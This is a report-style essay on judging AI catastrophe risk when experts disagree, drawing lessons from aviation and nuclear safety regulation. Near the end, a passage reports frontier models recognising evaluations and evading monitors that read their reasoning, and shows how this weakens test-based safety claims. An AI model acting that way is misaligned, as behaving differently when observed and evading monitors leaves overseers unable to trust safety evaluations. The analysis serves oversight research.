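Field concludes that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. That may be true, but people who find the arguments convincing are the ones who go on to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The sceptics in the 2023 project had studied the arguments for weeks and still rejected them, so teaching the concepts would probably not end the dispute.

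Selection affects both sides. People mostly go into AI safety because they are already worried, and the worried group in that project came through the effective altruism community and the funder, Open Philanthropy. The effect can be large. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Harvard audience's median estimate before the event was about ten times that of the AI researchers, which the paper attributes partly to who chose to come. At frontier AI companies, selection works in the other direction because some of the most worried people leave, as Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

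Financial interests also make experts' estimates harder to weigh. A company that profits from releasing models has a reason to play down the danger, so when Amodei or Hubinger gives a figure above 10%, it deserves some extra weight. Critics reply that frightening predictions make a product sound powerful and attract investors, as a *Nature* editorial suggested in 2023. Worried researchers outside the companies also have something at stake, since their work matters far more if they are right. A decision-maker should look for people who gain nothing either way. This is one reason to consult superforecasters, even though they underestimated AI.

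### How to average 0.1% and 20%

Suppose an official trusts two experts equally. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%. The ordinary average is just over 10%. The official could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999 for the first expert and 1 to 4 for the second. Multiplying 1/999 by 1/4 gives 1/3,996, and the square root of that is about 1/63. Odds of 1 to 63 are a chance of about 1.6%.

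If a project is worth doing only when its benefit exceeds the expected loss, a 10% risk allows possible losses up to about 10 times the benefit, and a 1.6% risk allows losses up to about 64 times the benefit. An official could approve or reject any project between those limits just by choosing how to average the experts' estimates.

The ordinary average is right if one of the experts is correct and the official has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, which averages to 10.05%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a technique equivalent to the geometric mean when experts have read the same evidence and judged it differently. The main advantage of the geometric mean is that the official gets the same answer whether the averaging comes before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a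 catastrophe is coming as if one is not. With the ordinary average, averaging first gives 53% and averaging afterwards gives 36%.

That inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because the alarming result is also evidence that the worried expert was right. The official should therefore trust that expert more, which brings the 36% back up to 53%.

A worse problem with the geometric mean is that one extreme estimate can dominate it. If the sceptic says 1 in 15 million instead of 0.1%, the ordinary average barely moves, but the geometric mean drops from 1.6% to about 0.013%. An expert who says 0% brings it to zero no matter how many others disagree. A developer that chose its own advisers could nearly always find such an expert, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse. For irreversible decisions, the ordinary average is probably safer.

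When many experts give estimates, officials often use the median. Some evidence supports this: the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But the median doesn't show how worried the most worried experts are. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%, while high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

Lohn thinks that asking only for a probability loses too much information. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, you have firm evidence for a star on one side in six, but as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the first figure Belief and the second Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance. Two experts could have equally strong evidence that a catastrophe will happen and still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, if the first also had strong evidence against it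 and the second had almost none.

Asking experts about the evidence on each side takes little time or money and could show where they really disagree, but the decision-maker must still choose how to act on their answers. When nobody knows much, almost any disaster has a high Plausibility, so a rule that stopped every project with a high Plausibility of disaster would stop nearly everything new. Lohn also admits that the methods for combining experts' answers can give strange results.

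### The value of waiting

A decision-maker does not always have to choose between the experts right away. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out that someone deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness should count the value of being able to decide later. A developer who waits a year can still build, but the wilderness cannot be recovered after it is built on.

Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit of 1 and that a catastrophe would do harm of 8. If the sceptic is right that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001, going ahead is worth 1 − 0.001 × 8 = 0.992. If the worried expert is right that it is 0.2, going ahead is worth 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6. A decision-maker who thinks the two experts equally likely to be right can expect 0.196 from going ahead now, which is better than doing nothing.

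Now suppose that a delay would lose 0.1 in value but show which expert is right. The decision-maker would then go ahead only if the sceptic was right. Waiting is worth half of 0.992, minus the 0.1, or 0.396. Acting now already looked worthwhile, but waiting is worth twice as much. If the harm from the catastrophe were 20 instead of 8, waiting would still be worth 0.39, while acting now would be worth about −1.

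Waiting is not always better, however. With the original numbers, it stops being worthwhile in these cases:

- The delay costs more than 0.3.
- The delay teaches too little. If it teaches nothing, the decision-maker just pays 0.1 to face the same choice. If it yields evidence that favours one expert, the evidence has to favour the right one at least 75% of the time.
- A rival acts in the meantime. If acting now would have stopped the rival, and the rival's project is just as risky, waiting is worse once the rival is more than two-thirds likely to act. If the rival's project is twice as risky, the figure is only 18%.

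Decision-makers may not learn much about AI from a delay. The sceptics and the worried experts found no question resolving by 2030 that would bring their views much closer, which suggests that a year's pause spent only watching would settle little. People might learn more from accidents. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and some panellists expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. But learning this way requires serious harm to happen, and even the first accident could be too severe to recover from.

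A delay can also help without settling the disagreement, if researchers use it to make the system safer. Suppose nobody learns which expert is right, but the safety work lowers the worried expert's estimate of the danger from 20% to 10%. Waiting and then going ahead is then worth 0.496, more than in the example where the delay settled the disagreement. A developer that asks for time should therefore explain how it will use it.

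### Expected value, worst cases and precaution

These calculations rely on probabilities that nobody knows well, but other decision rules rely on them less. The table applies the same numbers to three choices. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have.

| Choice | Value if the sceptic is right | Value if the worried expert is right | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
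| Act now | 0.992 | −0.6 | 0.196 | 0.6 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.892 | −0.1 | 0.396 | 0.1 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.992 |

Expected value favours waiting, and so does a rule that minimises the largest regret. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, favours never acting. That means giving up a likely gain of 0.892 to avoid losing 0.1. The economist John Harsanyi complained in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street. Maximin also gives no answer when every option has the same worst case. If humanity might also die out without advanced AI, for example in an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped, maximin gives no reason to prefer building it or leaving it alone.

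The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Almost nobody disputes this version, and it would permit safety rules for AI today. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, from a group of scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

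The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids regulation. A pause in AI, for example, might delay medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

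One reply is to limit the principle to cases where it does give clear advice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should follow maximin only when they have no reliable probabilities, face outcomes they could not accept, and care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the safe choice guarantees. The surveys suggest that AI meets the first condition, and extinction meets the second. Whether the third is met depends on the model. It seems to hold for a slightly better coding assistant, but not for a system that could cure people of a fatal disease.

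Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), answers Sunstein by requiring consistency, meaning that a precaution must not create a risk that the same version of the principle would forbid. A six-month delay to an ordinary upgrade easily meets this requirement, but bombing a rival's data centres would not. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes that takes cost into account, and thinks it can be worth paying to put off irreversible choices. The two sides are therefore closer on the most dangerous models than the dispute suggests.

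### Who should have to prove what?

When competent experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the decision to release it can depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on any survey of their views. Unresolved disagreement counts against release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but lets the release go ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

Häggström, who thinks the current risk is well into double digits, would put the burden of proof on developers even if others doubt that figure. There are good reasons to agree. The developer has the model, the test results and the profits, whereas critics usually cannot examine the system they would have to prove dangerous. The people at risk have also not agreed to take that risk.

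Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a new technology harmless. Testing cannot rule out every danger. Häggström notes that users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Requiring developers to prove with certainty that a technology is safe would therefore amount to a ban.

Courts require stronger proof when more is at stake, so they ask for more to imprison someone than to award damages. A decision-maker can roughly do the same by comparing expected harm with expected benefit. If a catastrophe would do 8 times as much harm as the technology would do good, the risk has to be below 12.5% to justify going ahead. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the risk has to be below 0.1%, so even at the sceptic's estimate of 0.1%, the expected harm would equal the benefit. A company could meet its burden of proof for a minor upgrade with modest evidence if the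 upgrade added almost no new danger, but citing a sceptic such as Yann LeCun would not be enough for a far more capable model.

The standard of evidence should also depend on what the evidence is meant to justify. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking an extreme risk seriously should be very low, and criticises the *Nature* editorial for dismissing leading scientists' concerns as fearmongering without comparable expertise on the other side. A 5% median estimate among AI researchers easily clears that bar. It is also a reasonable ground for a short delay, which sacrifices little and which people can end if the fear proves mistaken. Someone who wanted to ban advanced AI permanently would need much better evidence, because they too would be making a lasting decision for everyone.

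## How do aviation, nuclear power and other industries decide that a risk is low enough?

In aviation and nuclear power, a company must already show that its airliner or reactor is safe enough before it goes ahead, and a regulator can refuse permission. Regulators therefore had to decide what "safe enough" means. Most settled on numbers, though the reasoning behind them is rougher than their precision suggests.

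### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, sets stricter limits for failures that would do more harm. The limits below come from its 2024 guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis*.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
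| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last limit applies separately to each way in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. British officials worked it out for Concorde in the 1960s. They started from the accident rate of the time, about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. They therefore allowed Concorde no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

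The limit therefore combines the accident rate of the 1960s with a guess that 100 different failures could each cause a crash. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours between them, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening. If 100 different failures were at the limit, about ten aircraft would crash.

The FAA has kept this limit since 1982 because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. But it does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and it can reject a design that meets the limit by calculation if experience shows that the failure happens. With rare exceptions, it also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

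### The American goals for reactors

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power but left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection, without estimating how much risk remained. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety aims more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the two numerical objectives that the commissioners adopted in 1986:

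- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer, so limits of 0.1% of those rates come to 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that low.

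NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark, which is that a reactor's core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with 100 reactors exactly at that level could expect one such accident a century, though most accidents of this kind should release little radiation if the containment building holds.

Both objectives limit the risk to each person, regardless of how many people are exposed. The NRC's advisory committee pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985. A reactor beside a city could meet that objective as easily as one in a desert, even though a severe accident near the city would kill far more people. The objectives also leave out contaminated land. The NRC considered this problem in 2000 and again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but did not change the objectives.

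The NRC uses the objectives to judge whether its detailed regulations are strict enough. A company has to comply with those regulations, but the objectives do not decide whether a particular reactor gets a licence. In 1990 the commissioners judged estimates of accident risk too uncertain for that.

### The British limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained its limits on risk to the public because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended it in 1986. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) derived most of these limits from risks that people already live with.

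| Annual risk of death | What the limit is for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that large groups of workers should face | The riskier jobs in mining and other dangerous industries |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The public inquiry into the Hinkley Point C station |
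| 1 in 1 million | A level that normally justifies no further spending | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

The HSE wrote that the final judgement was also "for the people who have to bear the risks", not for experts alone. It published a first version in 1988 and invited comments, and the stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations came out of the Hinkley Point inquiry, so the public had some influence on the numbers. The comparison with traffic is weaker. Drivers get something in return for their risk, so it does not follow that a power station's neighbours should accept the same risk.

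For disasters that would affect a whole region, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked at the Thames Barrier, whose specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. The HSE took that figure as roughly the highest risk of a major disaster that society should tolerate. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they have a choice, as they do with nuclear power.

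In Britain, operators must stay within the limits and also make every risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, has no formula for gross disproportion, but its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) uses a cost of 10 times the benefit as a starting point for high risks.

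Suppose a £1 million barrier would lower the annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 workers over 20 years. It would prevent 50 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.1 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and the barrier would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to 10 times the benefit, or £2 million, so it has to build the barrier.

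Governments that want more nuclear power are now reconsidering this kind of duty. In July, the NRC proposed dropping a similar American rule on radiation and keeping only the dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard, but companies would lose a reason to stay well below the limits. The same month, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) says may be its most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

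In Britain, a government-appointed taskforce argued in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the government should set the national standard for tolerable risk, instead of leaving it to individual regulators. In March 2026, ministers agreed to appoint an independent panel to review how regulators interpret the current framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). Ministers answer to voters, which is a good reason for them to set the standard, but these ministers also want the power stations built.

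### Integrity levels for safety equipment

Chemical plants, factories and railways rely on automatic equipment to prevent accidents, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure rises. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades such equipment into four "safety integrity levels". To reach level 1, equipment that acts only occasionally must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed. The limits for levels 2, 3 and 4 are once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times. For equipment that works continuously, the limits run from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

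Suppose the gas reaches a dangerous pressure once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. If the company tolerated one explosion in 500 years, it could fail once in 50, and level 1 would be enough.

The standard does not set how many explosions are tolerable. For that, a British company could start from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which extended the nuclear framework to other industries. For software, the standard requires developers to use particular methods, which become stricter at higher levels. It doesn't expect anyone to measure a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out but repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur.

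### How an airliner gets approved

A new American airliner goes through roughly these steps:

1. Hazard analysis: the manufacturer lists what the aircraft's systems must do, such as steering and braking, and works out what would happen if each function failed. It proposes a class for each failure, which the FAA can dispute.
2. Allocation of the risk budget: the manufacturer's engineers divide each permitted probability among the parts. Suppose losing all hydraulic power would be catastrophic, and one hydraulic system fails once in 10,000 flight hours. Two independent systems would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 1 in 100 million, which is ten times too high. A third brings it down to 1 in a trillion.
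3. Evidence: the manufacturer tests parts, simulates failures and flies prototypes. Engineers trace the effects of each broken part upwards, and also work backwards from each possible disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
4. Independent review: FAA engineers and test pilots examine the evidence, although the agency can delegate much of this to approved employees of the manufacturer. In 1982 the FAA wrote that calculations should supplement its staff's judgement and not replace it.
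5. Licence: if the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer needs another approval to produce the aircraft, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. Other countries decide for themselves whether to accept the design, though they often rely on the FAA's work.
6. Monitoring: airlines and manufacturers must report serious defects. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and recommends changes, but the FAA decides whether to require them.
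7. Withdrawal: the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type. Other countries can ban it from their own airspace.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the hydraulic systems fail independently. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems at once. The pilots steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Manufacturers now look specifically for events, such as fires and burst engines, that could disable several safeguards together.

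Nuclear regulators keep similar powers after they grant a licence. A British site licence has 36 conditions, and breaking them can lead to an unlimited fine or prison. Operators must periodically compare old plants with modern standards, and the ONR can shut a plant down. A shutdown does not always remove the danger, since stored radioactive waste remains hazardous after work stops. An American licence also requires the operator to follow fixed operating limits and procedures and to carry out regular tests, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*.

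How independent a review is depends partly on who does it. After a presidential order in May 2025 to reform the agency, the NRC changed its rules so that companies applying for a commercial reactor licence can cite an earlier authorisation of the design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This avoids repeating work, but the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power. Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated it.

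### Prescriptive rules and safety cases

A regulator can prescribe what a company must build, or require the company to argue that its design is safe. The FAA does both. It mostly asks manufacturers to show how rarely a system will fail, but it prescribes particular features for evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability.

Prescriptive rules are easy to check and apply equally to all competitors. But they can lag behind new designs, and a company can obey all of them without thinking about a danger they don't mention. The ONR adds that a regulator that prescribes the design takes over some of the responsibility for its safety.

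British nuclear operators have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry found that the operator had not assessed its major hazards properly and recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator.

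A safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unexamined. The 2025 taskforce had a similar worry about nuclear power, and wanted safety cases to help operators run their plants instead of being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

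### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

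The rule against catastrophic single failures should have excluded this design, but it did not apply because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

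The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that reviewed designs on the agency's behalf, and by late 2016 the FAA had handed the unit 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

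Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The House committee thought delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation did not in itself make an aircraft unsafe, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. This distinction is reasonable, but delegation makes such ignorance more likely because the regulator sees less of the work.

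The FAA also failed to withdraw the aircraft in time. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and many other countries followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March. By then, passengers' best protection was other regulators' power to ground the aircraft without the FAA's agreement.

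The MAX returned to service in the United States 20 months later, with software that compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over the employees who check designs on its behalf, and protected those employees from interference by their managers. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act on it.

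Congress did not end delegation. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Passengers would probably pay that if they had to, since they spend far more on flights, but the agency would still have to recruit people who understand new aircraft as well as their designers do.

### What the methods assume

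Engineers can list the ways a brake might fail because they know what a brake is for. Standards for managing risk therefore begin with a system's intended use and boundaries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds these hard to state for a frontier model. Engineers also have to list nearly all the possible failures and judge their effects correctly. Boeing knew that MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could activate by mistake, but it misjudged what pilots would do. The FAA still does not think anyone can calculate the probability of such human errors.

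The calculations also need data. Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying the aircraft, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years. Engineers therefore measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the rate for the whole system, which works for pumps and valves that thousands of aircraft already use.

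Past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation does not apply its numerical framework to security, because an intelligent attacker plans around the defences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals, saying it had no basis for measuring the risk.

Finally, these methods suit accidents whose harm is limited to one aircraft or plant and the people nearby. Reactors fit this description only roughly, since the 1986 accident at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Still, other countries could study what went wrong and modify their own reactors, just as regulators could ground the remaining MAX aircraft until Boeing had changed the software.

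## Do those safety standards work for AI?

A company that wants to sell a new airliner has to keep the plane's risks below a numerical limit, show this using accepted methods, and get approval from someone outside the company. A law on AI could adopt any of these requirements without the others. The FDA, for example, approves new drugs without setting a general limit on how many patients a drug may harm.

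### The numerical limit

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public and 1,000 times the benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

Much lower estimates also exceed the nuclear benchmark. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. This is within the general limit but five times the nuclear benchmark. Both standards concern the risk to one person, and people would presumably want a stricter limit for a disaster that killed everybody at once.

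A personal estimate like Hubinger's may not be comparable to an engineer's failure rate. An engineer calculates the rate for one design from measurements of its parts, whereas Hubinger was judging a whole industry, including models that nobody has built yet. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A personal estimate mixes the two. For example, someone might say 10% because they think there is a one-in-ten chance that alignment methods don't work, and that disaster is almost certain if they don't.

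But engineers' numbers depend on judgement too. Suppose engineers calculate that a failure will happen once in a billion hours, but there is a 5% chance that they overlooked something and the true rate is once in a million. They should then expect about one failure in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit. With aircraft, though, regulators can check such calculations against decades of flights.

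The limit therefore works for AI as a statement of what people will tolerate. A developer who privately believes the risk is 10% cannot claim to be close to it. But a regulator could not use the limit to pass or fail a particular model, because nobody knows how to calculate its share of the total. A government also should not simply copy the nuclear figure. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and note that societies answer it differently for guns, cars and trains.

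### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly avoid probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers instead set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular precautions. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The definition doesn't cover how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt.

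Testers can check a threshold like this before release. But it does not account for conditions that make the same ability more dangerous, such as millions of people being able to use it or hospitals not having repaired their software. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and a "High" one for AI self-improvement. Such a release can be reasonable if the safeguards are good enough, but the threshold does not show how well they work.

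Some developers also assess only how much risk a model adds to what already exists, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. If an AI developer allowed each model to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single increase would look large.

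To make thresholds more cautious, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, users may get round the safeguards, and the model may improve after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. The code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", so two companies can both comply even if nobody can compare their risks.

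### Testing for rare failures

If a system fails at random λ times an hour on average, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. The chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives the three billion hours for an aircraft system. A single copy would need 340,000 years to run that long. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule that the test must last about three times the average time between failures that the testers want to demonstrate.

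Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but rarely by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for even one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993.

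A popular AI model, however, runs in far more copies than any flight computer. A million copies running continuously would log three billion hours in about four months. The amount of testing is therefore less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aviation, and the harder problem is determining what those hours would show about safety.

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the calculation is valid only if someone notices every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Years of normal operation would not reveal it, but the software would fail for a new customer whose equipment occasionally produced that combination. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer,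 the software soon stopped working properly.

People who attack AI models search for such unusual inputs. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Months of trouble-free use by ordinary customers are weak evidence of how a model will respond to attackers.

Extra copies also don't help measure a risk to the whole world, because there is only one world to observe. Showing with 95% confidence that AI causes a global catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without one.

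Regulators do not demand this kind of proof from aircraft software either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence, so engineers must also understand in detail how the system works inside. Under this approach, they write, no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its specification. The accidents involving software came from faulty requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

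### What makes AI models harder to assess

Engineers can check braking software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. An AI developer can write down how it wants a model to behave, but training produces billions of numbers that engineers can't compare with that description line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to arguing that the whole system is safe. General-purpose models make the first five steps difficult because nobody knows in advance what people will use the models for, and the next two difficult because nobody understands well enough how the models work.

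The FAA avoids the first problem by approving software only as part of a particular aircraft. But the same AI model might help a child with homework and write code for a power station, and a mistake that is harmless in the homework could be disastrous in the power station's code.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. An airliner's independent hydraulic systems will almost never all fail in the same hour. But if a model misses one dangerous request in 10,000, two more copies checking the same request will probably miss it too. Using models from different companies helps, though it is hard to say how much. Butler and Finelli warn that engineers cannot assume programs fail independently even when separate teams write them, and AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

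A model's abilities can also change after the assessment. Users find new ways to prompt it, and other companies connect it to tools or train it further. A regulator that approved a model in March might need to examine it again in June, even if the developer has not changed it.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a pump or a valve, might behave better when it is being inspected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limited what the alignment tests could show, and reports that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

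Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the model behaves in the tests as it would in normal use, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 count, and the developer can claim with the same confidence only that it fails less than once in 100 uses. If it recognises all of them, the developer learns nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

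Häggström concludes that testing a model that might deceive its testers is circular, and strictly speaking useless, because the testers must already trust the model to trust the results. This goes a little too far, since a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. And if a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it is capable of doing so, even if it was trying to deceive the testers. Häggström's objection does apply to reassuring results, which are the ones a developer needs to justify a release.

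Developers can make tests look more like real work. OpenAI, for instance, tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating how its own staff use its coding tool. It also monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools. Monitoring provides evidence from real situations, but only after people are exposed to the risk.

### Safety cases for AI

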